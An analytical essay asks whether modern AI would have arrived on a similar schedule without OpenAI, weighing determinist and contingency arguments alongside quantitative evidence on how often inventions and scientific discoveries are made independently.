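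He accepts that most technologies have prerequisites, but these usually allow more than one next step, and people choose which to take. Nothing about computers requires tools for attack to come before tools for defence. This is a fair objection to Heilbroner's idea of a single avenue of advance, but it leaves open how much the choice matters in the long run, since a technology that people skip today may arrive a few years later.

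Drago's main historical examples are renewable energy and the Moon landings. Governments and investors paid for renewable energy while it was still too expensive to compete with fossil fuels, and larger-scale production then helped lower the cost. The American government paid for the Moon landings without expecting a commercial return. Drago thinks they came generations ahead of their time, and he has some support in the fact that nobody went back for at least fifty years after the last landing in 1972. A determined funder can evidently bring an achievement forward by decades when there would otherwise be little money for the work. Whether OpenAI did anything comparable depends on how much money would have gone into AI without it, and Google was already spending heavily.

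Drago also sees modern AI as a product of choices. Google published the transformer although it might have profited more from keeping it secret. OpenAI's first donors did not expect a return. He says OpenAI released ChatGPT although most people there did not think it would succeed. These examples show that the prospect of profit alone did not determine what happened. But we can't conclude that the choices made modern AI arrive much earlier or later without knowing that nobody else would have made similar ones soon afterwards.

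Drago goes further and claims that these decisions brought general machine intelligence decades closer, because experts' estimates of how long it will take have shrunk tenfold since 2020. This doesn't follow, since experts could have shortened their estimates either because the technology sped up or because they learned that it was already closer than they had thought.

His point about talent is stronger. If AI were bound to arrive on schedule, firms would have little reason to fight over individual researchers, yet Meta reportedly offered one researcher $1 billion and had to add another $500 million before he accepted. The offer suggests Meta thought such people were very scarce. But in a market this large, a lead of a few months could be worth that much, so Meta could have had reason to pay it even if AI would have arrived only slightly later without him.

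Finally, Drago says that the determinist position cannot be tested. If a technology fails to appear, determinists can say that it must not have offered a decisive advantage, and if it appears late, they can say that some prerequisite must have been missing. This criticism is fair unless determinists commit to a time limit. Barnett and colleagues come close to this for GPT-4. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train it became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. Two years is a short wait, but because OpenAI trained the model, we cannot tell from this example how long the wait would have been without OpenAI.

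### A few events with very large effects

Accidents mostly cancel out when there are many of similar size, but determinists tend to assume that they cancel out in general. Suppose a hundred independent events each move the date of an invention by one month, with equal odds of moving it forward or back. Most of the changes cancel, and the net shift is typically around ten months. But if one more event can move the date by ten years, it matters more than all the others together.

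History does seem to contain moments when one person's decision could have changed what followed. On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning systems reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and did not report an attack to his superiors. If he had, they might have recognized the error themselves, but they might also have launched a nuclear war, in which case there would be no AI industry today.

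This is a good argument against the claim that the whole course of civilisation is fixed, but it is much less informative about a particular laboratory. If only a few events have enormous effects, we need some reason to count the founding of OpenAI among them. Petrov's decision counts because a nuclear war would have destroyed the prerequisites for AI and all the backup causes at once. Without OpenAI, Google, DeepMind, the universities and the chip manufacturers would still have existed. OpenAI's absence could still have had a large effect if the differences had grown over time, but we would need evidence of that growth, which the Petrov example cannot provide.

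### Societies that did things differently

Barnett and colleagues stressed the likeness between Aztec Mexico and Spain, but Drago points to the wheel. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. The Maya even built raised, paved roads where carts could have run, one of them almost straight for more than sixty miles. So if Ogburn was wrong and people did invent the wheel more than once, in Mesoamerica the invention still did not lead to the use that seems obvious to us.

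There are many other cases of divergence. The Inca ran an empire with the help of khipus, coloured and knotted strings that recorded population, production and tribute (Macmillan, *Trade and Technology*). Greek craftsmen in the second century BC built a geared device for tracking the heavens, and according to Drago, nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. The people of Cahokia, on the Mississippi, developed a large hierarchical society without writing. Matthijs Maas, who is writing a series of essays on technological contingency and the future of AI, has collected examples like these as evidence that societies have more workable paths of technological development than we would naively assume.

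Maas's *No True Scotland* answers the objection that ancient and medieval societies are too different from ours to matter. The title alludes to the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone protects a generalisation by declaring that the exceptions do not count. If we define a civilisation as a society with monumental buildings, roads and an army, it is circular to conclude that all civilisations had these things. If we judge societies by what has survived, we miss what they made from perishable materials, such as the wooden towers the Kushan built in what is now Peshawar, which were at least 400 feet high and later burned down. If we count only the societies that outlasted their rivals, we have already selected for success.

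Maas takes more seriously the idea that the industrial revolution changed how technology develops, so that only societies on the way to it are relevant. Heilbroner's point about market economies is a version of this. Maas replies that historians disagree about what caused the industrial revolution. Cheap coal, a large population, the printing press and a culture of improvement are all candidates, and each would make different earlier technologies relevant. He recommends admitting premodern cases as evidence and then deciding how much weight to give them. He agrees that we can learn more from recent societies because they are more like ours.

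That rule is sensible, but it only modestly supports the view that AI could have developed differently. There is a much stronger case for considering the evidence than for giving it much weight here. Heilbroner's argument requires only that modern firms search for profitable inventions more systematically than the Maya did, which they plainly do, and not that there was a sharp break in history.

Determinists can also reply that different societies had different resources. Mexico had no large animals to pull a cart, so a cart was less useful there. Drago objects that people could have used wheelbarrows or pulled carts themselves, and that the Inca had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. The potter's wheel is the hardest case to explain by resources, since it needs no animal. Resources probably account for a good part of the difference but not all of it. For AI, though, the point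 about resources helps the determinist. A laboratory in a world without OpenAI would have had access to much the same chips, text and money as a laboratory in ours, so one common source of divergence would have been largely absent.

Another answer is that the unusual technologies were dead ends. Perhaps khipus would never have led to the printing press, but Maas points out that most societies with writing never had an industrial revolution either. It is also hard to know where a technology would have led if conquest had not cut its development short. Even a real dead end may last for centuries, so a form of AI that would have disappeared by 2100 could still have been the one in use in 2026.

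The best answer is that competition removes technological variants. Once a society with better ships or weapons meets its neighbours, they must copy it or risk defeat, so in the long run everyone uses similar tools. Maas notes exceptions, such as the Sea Peoples, who helped to bring down more sophisticated states at the end of the Bronze Age. But the tendency seems real, and it should be far stronger among AI companies, which sell to the same customers and can copy a rival's product within months. However, competition can only select from what somebody has already built. Drago observes that if the Romans had never made their unusually durable concrete, nobody would have known that later concrete was inferior. Similarly, if no company had released a popular chatbot, other companies would have had none to copy, and customers might not have realised that they wanted one.

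## The case that the direction is fixed but the date and form are not

On a middle view, competition determines the rough direction of technology, while people and accidents determine when it arrives and what form it takes. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has done much to explain how both could be true. He studied technological determinism as a doctoral student and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, the company most likely to have taken OpenAI's place. He set out his view in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation.

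### Kinds of determinism

When Dafoe began his doctorate at Cornell, he wanted to explain why technology follows steady long-run trends. His department told him this was technological determinism and that nobody serious believed in it. He thinks the label covers several claims, some of them hard to deny.

Dafoe uses the term "technological politics" for the idea that people can pursue political goals through design. For example, the planners of the Paris boulevards made them straight partly so that cavalry could reach a riot quickly. Technological momentum is the claim that a system becomes hard to abandon once people have spent enough on it, as with American cities laid out for cars. Langdon Winner, a scholar of technology, stressed that inventions have effects nobody planned, so neither a fixed structure nor human choice decides where history goes. Other determinists claim that in the long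 run technology follows much the same course whatever particular people want.

If technology follows the same course whoever develops it, OpenAI's absence would have mattered little. But if early designs shape behaviour and early spending is hard to reverse, it matters a great deal who develops the technology first. Someone can therefore be a determinist about technology's effects on society and still think OpenAI changed history.

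### Close up and from far away

Determinism's main critics were the social constructivists, who study how the ideas and interests of the people involved shaped an invention. They point out that the bicycle could have looked different, because its early makers had competing visions of it. Dafoe doesn't dispute such findings. He observes that researchers who study individual decisions and conversations usually conclude that people controlled the outcome, while those who compare whole societies over long periods usually find patterns that no one chose. He thinks both can be right, because some patterns exist only on a large scale.

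His analogy is scientists who study water. Some have shown that wind makes ripples, and others that thrown rocks make waves. Then a colleague notices that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. The others would be wrong to dismiss this just because nobody can yet explain how the Moon moves water, though their colleague owes them an explanation.

Dafoe's examples of large-scale patterns include Moore's law (the steady exponential growth in the density of transistors on a chip) and the recovery of Germany and Japan, whose economies returned to their prewar paths less than a decade after the devastation of the Second World War. The recovery is a good example of a large difference that shrank, but it is an easy case because engineers in both countries still knew how to build what they had lost. Without OpenAI, by contrast, somebody would have had to build a popular chatbot for the first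 time.

How important a laboratory seems depends partly on the timescale. On a chart of the last thousand years, a chatbot in 2022 and a chatbot in 2027 are almost the same point, but five years is a long time for an investor or a regulator. Two people could agree on every fact about OpenAI and still disagree about its importance because one is thinking in centuries and the other in years.

### How competition selects

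Dafoe's explanation for the large-scale patterns is military-economic adaptationism, the theory that competition for wealth and security weeds out groups that decline useful technologies. It works in steps:

1. Someone invents a technology, which each group is free to use, ignore or ban.
2. One group uses it in a way that brings more wealth or military power.
3. That group gains territory, customers or capital at the expense of groups that do without.
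4. The others adopt the technology too, or go on losing resources to those who have it.
5. Leaders come to expect this and adopt promising technologies before a rival forces them to.

Dafoe writes that technology merely opens the door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Bertram's *International Competition in Historical Materialism* proposed a similar idea to repair Marx's theory of history, but claimed only that a higher level of technology makes a society more likely to survive conflict and competition.

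Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, objected that fear of a French invasion hardly shapes Britain's housing policy. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined, but said that warnings about falling behind an adversary still influence domestic politics. The fifth step is why he thinks competition can have an effect even when wars are rare. That step also makes the theory harder to test, because a leader who anticipates competition may act just like one who believes in capitalism or national greatness. Dafoe accepts that this is a methodological problem.

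The speed of selection depends on how large the advantage is. Suppose that the resources of groups using a technology grow faster than those of other groups by a rate s per year. For the users' share of all resources to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, the ratio between the two must go from 1:9 to 9:1, an 81-fold increase, which takes

T = ln(81) / s ≈ 4.4 / s

years. An advantage of one percentage point a year takes about 440 years to do this, and an advantage of twenty points takes about 22. The first four steps can therefore lead to the same end in both cases, centuries apart.

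Dafoe's main historical case is Japan under the Tokugawa regime, which lasted roughly 200 to 250 years. The government gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, and by his account the skill was eventually lost. In 1853 US Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and said he would return with more ships. About fifteen years of upheaval followed, and then Japan's new leaders set out to learn everything they could about Western industry.

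Japan's case shows how outside pressure can end a society's choice, but also how long the choice can last. As an island, Japan was hard to invade, which gave its rulers two centuries of freedom that a country on the Asian steppe would not have had. And what the Japanese adopted already existed elsewhere.

### Where the pressure is weak

Competition does little to speed up the adoption of technology when there are few serious rivals. PoliSciData summarises research which found that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread more widely among states. Changes in the distribution of power came before changes in the speed of adoption, which is some evidence that the first caused the second, though something else could have caused both.

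A slow or small payoff also weakens the pressure. Dafoe, drawing on the historian Thomas Hughes, writes that Britain kept its local electricity systems, which suited its idea of democracy, until the Second World War made their extra cost too great. Human cloning has offered even less reward. Karpf, in *The Myth of Technological Inevitability*, recalls a February 2001 magazine cover story predicting that someone would clone a human within a year, but nobody is known to have done it since.

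Substitutes help too, as coal and gas did for countries that turned down nuclear power. An agreement could also help if it covered every group that stood to gain from breaking it and the others could detect a breach. Dafoe thinks that with real global coordination, humanity could deploy AI only as far as was safe, but he doesn't think the great powers have anything like that.

The pressure to adopt AI looks strong because rival companies and states are pursuing it and it has no obvious substitute. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) compares AI to electricity, another technology with uses throughout the economy, and argues that such technologies may change warfare more profoundly than particular weapons do.

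However, this pressure comes from rivals. Google declared its "code red" after ChatGPT came out, so without OpenAI it would have had less reason to hurry. Because competition is what makes a popular chatbot likely in the long run, having one fewer competitor is a reason to expect it later.

The belief that AI is inevitable also adds pressure to build it. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace part of the modern argument for inevitability to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist. In 1983 Vinge claimed that people could be more certain that technology would transform humanity than of the technical steps leading there. Ten years later he added that people would do anything to be first. Fisher and Severini point out that anyone who believes this has a reason to race. Altman reasoned similarly in his 2015 email to Musk, where he argued for starting another laboratory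 because AI was coming anyway.

### When an invention becomes likely

Selection starts only once an invention exists, so Dafoe needs a separate reason to think someone will make it. For AI, he points to the cost of computing. Researchers had the idea of training neural networks by gradient descent (adjusting the connections in small steps to reduce the network's errors) well before they could do much with it, because computing was too expensive. That cost limits how early AI could have arrived. He argues that cheap computing also makes a very late date unlikely, because once any doctoral student can afford the experiment, someone will probably find the idea and see how useful it is.

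Heilbroner's constraints had no such upper limit, and a calculation with invented figures suggests how much that could matter. The discovery rate is the chance per year that someone makes a discovery not yet made. If it stays at 5 per cent, the chance that the discovery has been made reaches 50 per cent after about 14 years and 95 per cent after nearly 60. If the rate starts at 5 per cent but doubles every two years as more people can afford to try, those times fall to about five and nine years.

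This argument is strong for ideas that people can test cheaply, and the transformer may be one. It is weaker for GPT-3, which needed a training run so large and expensive that few groups could have attempted it in 2020. A low cost also doesn't guarantee that anyone will try an idea, as the late arrival of the hourglass suggests.

Dafoe does give a figure for one technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on human preferences. OpenAI worked on it in 2017, and it came from researchers who were worried about safety. Dafoe suggests that with no investment in safety at all, it might have arrived about two years later, once the market demanded assistants that did what users asked. This is a guess made in conversation, and it concerns the loss of a whole research community rather than one company. If it is roughly right, losing OpenAI alone would probably have delayed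 the technique less, since researchers elsewhere shared the same worries.

### How far early events matter

Dafoe leans towards inevitability. He thinks people often exaggerate path dependence, in which the outcome of a process depends on the order of earlier events, including small or chance ones. For example, he doubts that heavy early investment in a different technology would usually have put it in the lead, because he thinks costs and benefits matter more than early choices.

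Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, gives early events more weight. He imagines a world whose history diverged from ours shortly after our species evolved, and asks what its technology would look like in 2022, assuming it had come to improve regularly. He concludes that path dependence is probably strong but limited. People can greatly change the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but the major kinds will tend to turn up eventually in one form or another.

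Part of his case rests on the number of possible inventions. Many new technologies combine older ones, and just 100 components can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Inventors try few of these combinations, and not very systematically. Combinations that get an early lead, often by accident, attract more work and pull further ahead. But most combinations may be useless, people can discover the same regularities in nature by many routes, and human inventors, unlike evolution, can look ahead. Nobody knows how small the useful share is, so these objections are better evidence that limits exist than evidence for any particular limit.

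Clancy disagrees with stronger determinists because he thinks the order of inventions could also have been different. *Progression of the Inevitable* takes inevitability to mean that if history ran again, the same inventions, described abstractly, would appear in roughly the same relative order. The middle position therefore has at least two versions, depending on whether a fixed direction includes a fixed order.

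A version of this case that is determinist about society comes from Keller, who describes the disagreement with Barnett and colleagues in *Water Above the Ocean* as one between kinds of technodeterminist. Keller believes that how people produce things strongly shapes how they live. Rice farmers, for example, have to coordinate their irrigation, while wheat suits family farms. But Keller rejects the conclusion that nobody can change where technology leads. Barnett and colleagues use the image of a stream, and Keller responds that much of the world's water is in clouds, lakes and glaciers, some of it frozen for more than a million years. The Amish still live largely without modern technology, although Keller concedes that in a feudal age a less efficient society would have been conquered.

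Keller's best example is the end of British rule in America, India, Canada and Australia, which Keller thinks was bound to happen because Britain was too small to run so large an empire for ever. America broke away quickly, Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, and India's independence came with hundreds of thousands of deaths and the displacement of millions. America also won its independence more than 160 years before India did. These were different countries, so the paths they took don't explain all of these differences. But the example does show that someone could correctly predict the outcome and still know little about its date or human cost.

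### What the middle view rules out

Drago's complaint that nobody can test determinism applies even more to the middle view, which leaves both the date and the form open. The complaint is correct if the "direction" is vague enough. Some machine that helps people write was almost certain to appear eventually, but hardly anyone denies that.

Defenders can answer by specifying both a capability and a time limit. *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a list of 23 people who invented incandescent bulbs before Edison, which is much better evidence that some electric bulb was inevitable than that Edison's design was. For OpenAI, a suitable capability would be a program that has learned from a very large body of text and can answer ordinary questions for the general public. A defender might predict that, without OpenAI, other people would have built one within ten years, but on a different date and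 in a different form, perhaps inside a search engine or sold only to businesses.

Committing to a date is risky. Fisher and Severini report that the historian Henry Adams predicted in 1909 that technological progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest, and he was wrong. But that risk makes the claim worth testing. Nobody can observe a world without OpenAI, so the evidence has to come from similar cases. If technologies often went uninvented for a generation after their inventors dropped out, even with cheap prerequisites and eager rivals, then the direction was not fixed. If a replacement usually appeared within weeks in the same form, then the date and form were nearly fixed too.

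### Where the three positions disagree

Much of the disagreement is about backup causes. How often they exist is a separate question from how quickly they act. People also disagree about lock-in, where an established path is too hard to leave even if another would have served as well or better, and about how well anyone can judge these questions.

| Point in dispute | AI would have come anyway | History could have taken another path | Direction fixed, date and form open |
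|---|---|---|---|
| How often backups exist | Almost always, for valuable technologies | Less often than lists of multiples suggest | Usually, for broad capabilities |
| How long backups take | Not long once the prerequisites exist | Anything from months to centuries | Often years, depending on cost and competition |
| Whether early events lock a path in | Rarely, because efficient designs win | Often | More often for form and ownership than for broad capabilities |
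| How well anyone can judge | Well, from prerequisites and incentives | Poorly, because small causes can have large effects | Better for direction than for dates |

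## How often a discovery has a second discoverer

Researchers can get some idea of how replaceable a discoverer is by counting the share of discoveries that more than one team made independently, since each team is a backup cause for the other. The counts vary widely. By one measure, only about one US patent in five thousand has a second, independent inventor, while by another, more than half of famous inventions had someone else working on them.

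### Lists of cases

Ogburn and Thomas's 1922 list of multiple discoveries has 148 entries, according to the online magazine Heleo, and they thought further research could extend it considerably. Brian Potter writes in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Construction Physics, 2025) that Merton had found 261 cases by 1961, though other accounts put the number at 264. Merton wrote in 1963 that there were thousands in the history of science.

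A list of multiple discoveries, however long, cannot show what share of discoveries had more than one discoverer. That also requires a count of discoveries that had only one, and people who collect multiple discoveries have no reason to count those. The 148 cases could be half of the important discoveries or a tiny fraction of them.

Merton also pointed out that historians usually know who made a discovery, but not how many other people worked on the same problem and failed. So nobody can say how many researchers, and how good, must work on a problem before a solution becomes likely within a given time. He concluded that if funding agencies avoid "wasteful duplication" by paying for only one project on each problem, a discovery that seemed inevitable may not come for some time.

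He also noticed that a second discoverer can matter even when the first has already succeeded. Scientists have published results that everyone ignored until somebody else found them again. In such cases the later discovery changed the field, so a historian who removes the earliest discoverer from a counterfactual history will remove the wrong person.

### Surveys and censuses

To estimate how often a discovery has a second discoverer, researchers need a set of discoveries that they did not choose for having one. Clancy has gathered several attempts to do this.

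In the spring of 1966, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Of those who answered, 63 per cent said that someone else had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, and 16 per cent said it had happened more than once. Only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened with their current research. Clancy assumes that people were on average halfway through their projects, which puts the risk of being beaten over a whole project at about 2.5 per cent.

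The two results are compatible. A scientist who takes on forty projects, each with a 2.5 per cent risk, has a 64 per cent chance of losing at least one of them to someone else. Scientists therefore often experience independent discovery, even though it rarely affects any given project. To judge what would happen without a particular laboratory, we need the rate per discovery.

The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied simultaneous discovery in structural biology, using archive records rather than scientists' memories. Researchers in this field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins by passing X-rays through crystals. Before publishing a structure, a team normally deposits it in the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it confidential until the paper comes out. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams had independently been working on closely related proteins,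 which happened for 2.9 per cent of proteins from 1999 to 2017.

This is probably the best evidence of its kind, because it covers nearly all the work in one field. But the archive contains only completed structures, so it omits a team that was a year behind and gave up after reading its rival's paper, even though that team could have completed the structure if its rival had not.

Painter and colleagues searched papers on evolutionary medicine, the application of evolutionary theory to health, for technical words that had not appeared in the field before 2007. They found 3,488 that also appeared in at least one later year. For 197 of these words, or 5.6 per cent, more than one paper introduced the word in the same year. Some of those papers had the same author, so Clancy thinks the true rate of independent discovery is lower, perhaps 2 or 3 per cent.

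Michaël Bikard searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for pairs that other papers often cite together inside the same brackets, which suggests that both reported the same finding. He found 10,927 pairs. Many had appeared back to back in the same issue of a journal, which is one way editors recognise a joint discovery. Dividing the number of pairs by the 29.3 million papers in PubMed gives a naive rate of about 0.04 per cent. However, Bikard's method can detect a pair only if each paper has at least five citations and three of the papers that cite both are available in full. Nobody knows how many papers qualify. If one in ten does, the rate rises to about 0.4 per cent, and if one in a hundred does, to nearly 4 per cent. The pairs are useful for studying what happens after a double discovery, but they are weak evidence of how often one occurs.

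### Patents

Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied earlier. When two applications described substantially the same invention, the patent office opened an "interference" to decide who invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy makes the generous assumption that every one was a real case of independent invention, and calculates that they equal 0.02 per cent of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications from the years when the disputes probably began.

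This figure is very low, and probably too low, because an interference could begin only if both inventors applied for patents. The count omits any inventor who heard that a competitor was ahead and didn't apply, to save the legal fees. Gray was nearly omitted in this way when he decided not to contest Bell's claim.

Patent records also show a slower kind of repetition, in which someone tries to patent an invention that another person patented years earlier. Cotropia and Schwartz studied 1.4 million US patents issued between 1999 and 2007. Examiners cited about 14 per cent of them in rejecting applications, filed between 2008 and 2017, for lack of novelty. But many of these rejections concerned only part of an application, and applicants often claim too much at first and then narrow their claims. Using other data on how many applications eventually fail, Clancy estimates that at most about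 57 per cent of such rejections end the application. That lowers the estimated share of patents reinvented over a decade from 14 per cent to about 8 per cent.

He rightly puts little weight on this figure, because it includes people who tried to adapt a patented invention they had seen and did not change it enough, and leaves out people who could have reinvented something but searched the records first and stopped. Lück and colleagues studied what happened after 2000, when the US patent office began to publish most applications 18 months after filing rather than only once it granted a patent. The number of new applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5 to 15 per cent. Some inventors had evidently been repeating work they could not have known about, but most of the overlap had other causes.

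### Famous inventions

Potter studied inventions that nearly everyone agrees were important, which are a closer comparison for AI than the average patent. He started with Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which accepts only those with a profound, worldwide and lasting effect, and kept the about 190 entries from 1800 to 1970. He then searched the history of each for other inventors.

Potter counted some inventors who had only described the idea, if their mechanism could plausibly have worked. Julius Lilienfeld, for example, filed a patent for a kind of transistor in 1926, more than twenty years before Bell Labs applied for its own. He probably never built one, and with the materials of the time he almost certainly couldn't have. Potter also counted serious attempts that failed, such as Wilhelm Ostwald's effort to make ammonia with high pressure and a metal catalyst, the approach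 that later worked for Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch. His strictest category was for inventions that at least two people completed or came close to completing, such as stainless steel, which seven men in four countries discovered independently.

Of the roughly 190 inventions, 105 (55 per cent) had some kind of multiple effort, and 72 (38 per cent) had multiple successes or near-successes. The overall rate changed little between 1800 and 1970, and Potter found no clear difference between electrical, chemical, mechanical, electronic and medical inventions.

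Potter had to use a good deal of judgment to decide which efforts were independent. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both found ways to vulcanise rubber (harden it with heat and sulphur), but Hancock apparently started only after he had obtained a sample of Goodyear's product, so he would not have made the discovery without Goodyear. Potter tried to exclude copies like this, but he did not exclude people simply because they might have heard of somebody else's work. Where historians called two efforts independent, he generally believed them. He says he will have made some mistakes.

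For 62 per cent of the inventions, Potter found nobody else who had succeeded or nearly succeeded. The blog (Roughly) Daily (2025), introducing the essay, was therefore fair to say that "heroic" inventors are "often" better understood as the winners of close races, but "usually" would have been too strong. Not all the races were close. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than thirty attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831, the year Cyrus McCormick first operated his. The idea was clearly obvious to many people, but getting from it to McCormick's machine took 45 years.

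### Why the figures differ so much

| Source of the figure | What counted as a multiple | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds | Two patent applications that led to an interference decision | 0.02% of patents |
| Hagstrom | Someone else reached the result of a current project first | About 2.5% of projects |
| Hill and Stein | Two teams independently worked on closely related proteins | 2.9% of proteins |
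| Painter and colleagues | Two papers introduced the same technical word in one year | 5.6% of new words |
| Clancy, from patent rejections | A later application failed because the invention was not new | At most 8% of patents in ten years |
| Potter, strict count | Someone else succeeded or nearly did | 38% of famous inventions |
| Potter, broad count | Someone else at least described a workable idea | 55% of famous inventions |

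Some of the difference comes from the choice of cases. Most patents cover small improvements that nobody else was looking for, whereas lists of historic inventions contain the ones that changed the world. Historians also study famous inventions, so a second inventor is more likely to be recorded. If two people had invented the same type of hinge in 1890, probably nobody would have written about either of them. Potter would have liked to study less prominent inventions for comparison but expected to find too little documentation.

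Whether a discovery counts as a multiple also depends on how "the same" is defined and how much time is allowed between discoverers. With a loose enough definition and a long enough period, almost anything has a second inventor. Lilienfeld's patent makes the transistor a multiple in the broad count, but someone who had only described how to work out the shape of a protein would not appear in the Protein Data Bank. The time allowed differs even more. Painter and colleagues required two papers to introduce a word in the same year, while the electric telegraph counts as a multiple even though Francisco Salvá proposed one in 1804 and Samuel Morse did not start work until 1832.

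The remaining explanation is that more people search where they expect to find something valuable. In a companion study, Hill and Stein predicted how many citations a protein's structure would bring, using only information available before work on it began, such as whether the protein occurs in humans. Proteins with the highest predicted citations attracted far more teams. One group of related proteins received almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. They also found that papers on proteins with more than one discoverer received 26 citations over the next five years, compared with 17 for the others. The predicted citations are better evidence than these actual counts, because two papers on the same protein may draw attention to each other.

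Other data also suggest that more important work is more often duplicated. In Hagstrom's survey, scientists with more citations were more likely to have had someone else publish their result first, even after he adjusted for the number of papers they had published. Among US patents, the more valuable ones were more likely to block a later application. So a rate of 3 per cent for ordinary research and a much higher one for famous inventions can both be right. It is hard to say how much of the gap is due to importance and how much to looser definitions, since nobody has applied the same definition to both.

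### How long the wait might be

Most of these figures describe discoveries that two teams made at about the same time. For a world without the first team, we want to know when somebody else would have made the discovery later. Clancy gets from one to the other by assuming that the risk of losing a race is also the discovery rate after one runner drops out. If someone working on an idea for a year has a 3 per cent chance of being beaten to it, then after that person gives up, there is a 3 per cent chance each year that someone else will make the discovery. With a yearly chance p, the probability that nobody has made it after t years is

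(1 − p)^t

If the annual chance of rediscovery is 3 per cent, the chance that a discovery would still be missing after 20 years is 0.97^20, or 54 per cent. At 10 per cent a year, which Clancy suggests might apply to important ideas, it is 12 per cent. Rediscovery becomes more likely than not after about 23 years at the lower rate and less than seven at the higher one.

The result depends on how long a project takes. If the 3 per cent risk was spread over two years of work, the yearly chance is about half as large, and the chance that the discovery is still missing after twenty years rises to 74 per cent. Clancy concludes that most papers and patents, if erased from history, would probably have had no independent replacement within two decades.

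He raises the two main reasons to be careful with this calculation. It treats all ideas alike, although the evidence on proteins suggests that they differ enormously. It also assumes that the rate never changes. New knowledge and cheaper tools can make a missed discovery easier every year, as Dafoe argued about cheap computing. Or the field may move on to other questions, leaving fewer people likely to find it. For a laboratory in a field that is attracting more people and money, a rising rate seems the better assumption, but we cannot tell from the figures on simultaneous discovery how fast it would rise.

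### Discovery as a lottery

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton used a different method to estimate how many discoveries might have been missed. Price compared researchers to blindfolded men picking apples from a tree, where each apple is a possible discovery. Some apples end up in one man's hand, a few in several men's hands, and others stay on the tree. On this account, a discovery made by several researchers was not necessarily inevitable, because some such overlaps would occur by chance alone.

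If there are many researchers, each has a small chance of making a given discovery, and none of them affects the others, then the number of people who make it follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events:

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Here P(k) is the probability that exactly k people make the discovery, m is the average number of discoverers, e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1). So the probability that nobody makes it is e^(−m). If there are as many men as apples, m is 1, and about 37 per cent of the apples stay on the tree.

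We can't count the discoveries that nobody made, but we can count how many of the known ones are multiples. In this model, that share is the probability of at least two discoverers divided by the probability of at least one, which simplifies to

share of multiples = 1 − m / (e^m − 1)

The equation can also be used to estimate m from the share of inventions that are multiples. Potter began his essay by asking whether we would get the same inventions if we re-rolled the dice of history, and his figures can illustrate an answer. If 38 per cent of known inventions are multiples, m is about 0.89. The average is below one because it includes inventions that nobody makes. A given invention would then be missing from a rerun e^(−0.89), or 41 per cent, of the time. With the broader figure of 55 per cent, m is about 1.44 and the chance that an invention is missing falls to 24 per cent. So even if most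 inventions on a list are multiples, about a quarter of them could be missing from a rerun, at least in the same period.

The same calculation for protein structures, with multiples at 2.9 per cent, gives an m of about 0.06 and a miss rate of 94 per cent. But this covers only the short time before one team's publication leads the others to stop, so it doesn't mean that biologists would never have found 94 per cent of the structures.

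The model behind these numbers assumes that nobody hears about anyone else's success. In practice, news of an invention stops other people from working on it, which hides multiples that would otherwise have occurred and makes the miss rate look too high. Counting an early description or a near-success as a full invention makes the rate look too low, since some of the people behind these partial efforts would never have finished.

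The most serious assumption is that every invention has the same odds. Suppose one possible invention in ten is obvious and has an average of two inventors, while the other nine are obscure and have an average of only 0.1. Then 37 per cent of the known inventions would be multiples, which is very close to what Potter found. But a rerun would miss 14 per cent of the obvious inventions and 90 per cent of the obscure ones. Known inventions would be split about evenly between the two kinds, so a rerun would miss 52 per cent of them overall, not 41 per cent. The share of multiples is nearly the same as it was with equal odds, but the chance that a rerun would miss a particular invention is very different.

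Simonton found a similar problem when he simulated several versions of the lottery. He varied the chances of success in some, and in others he let researchers hear of one another's successes and failures. All the versions produced the same pattern of single, double and triple discoveries, but they produced different numbers of discoveries that nobody made. A model can therefore fit the historical record well and still give the wrong miss rate.

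A rerun also differs from removing one team because it gives everyone new luck, including the original inventor, who might succeed again. If we remove only the inventor, the raw count is a more direct guide. Potter found that for 38 per cent of the inventions, someone else had succeeded or come close. The true share that someone else would have invented could be higher, because other people stopped when they heard the news, or lower, because some of those who came close would never have succeeded.

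### Importance seen before and after

Clancy concludes that the "main trunk" of science and technology is fairly secure, while the smaller branches could easily have developed differently. But he makes an exception for ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. When a discovery looks valuable in advance, many people look for it, so losing one team does limited harm. If hardly anyone expects an idea to matter, only one person may be working on it. If that person gives up, it could be a long time before anyone tries again, even if the idea would eventually have changed a great deal.

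Potter thinks his results make this less of a worry. His list includes inventions that people wanted before they had them, such as a lamp that would not set off explosions in coal mines. It also includes findings whose importance became clear only later, such as electrical induction, the production of a current by a changing magnetic field. Multiples are common on the list as a whole, but he acknowledges that this is only weak evidence unless someone compares the two groups. Even that comparison would leave out any world-changing ideas that people overlooked, because the list includes only discoveries and inventions that somebody made.

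People can also see that a problem is important without seeing that a particular solution is. Many companies wanted a better way to copy documents, but Carlson had no close rival in trying to do it with static electricity. Counting those companies would have made the invention of the photocopier seem almost certain, but the number of people trying his approach was more relevant.

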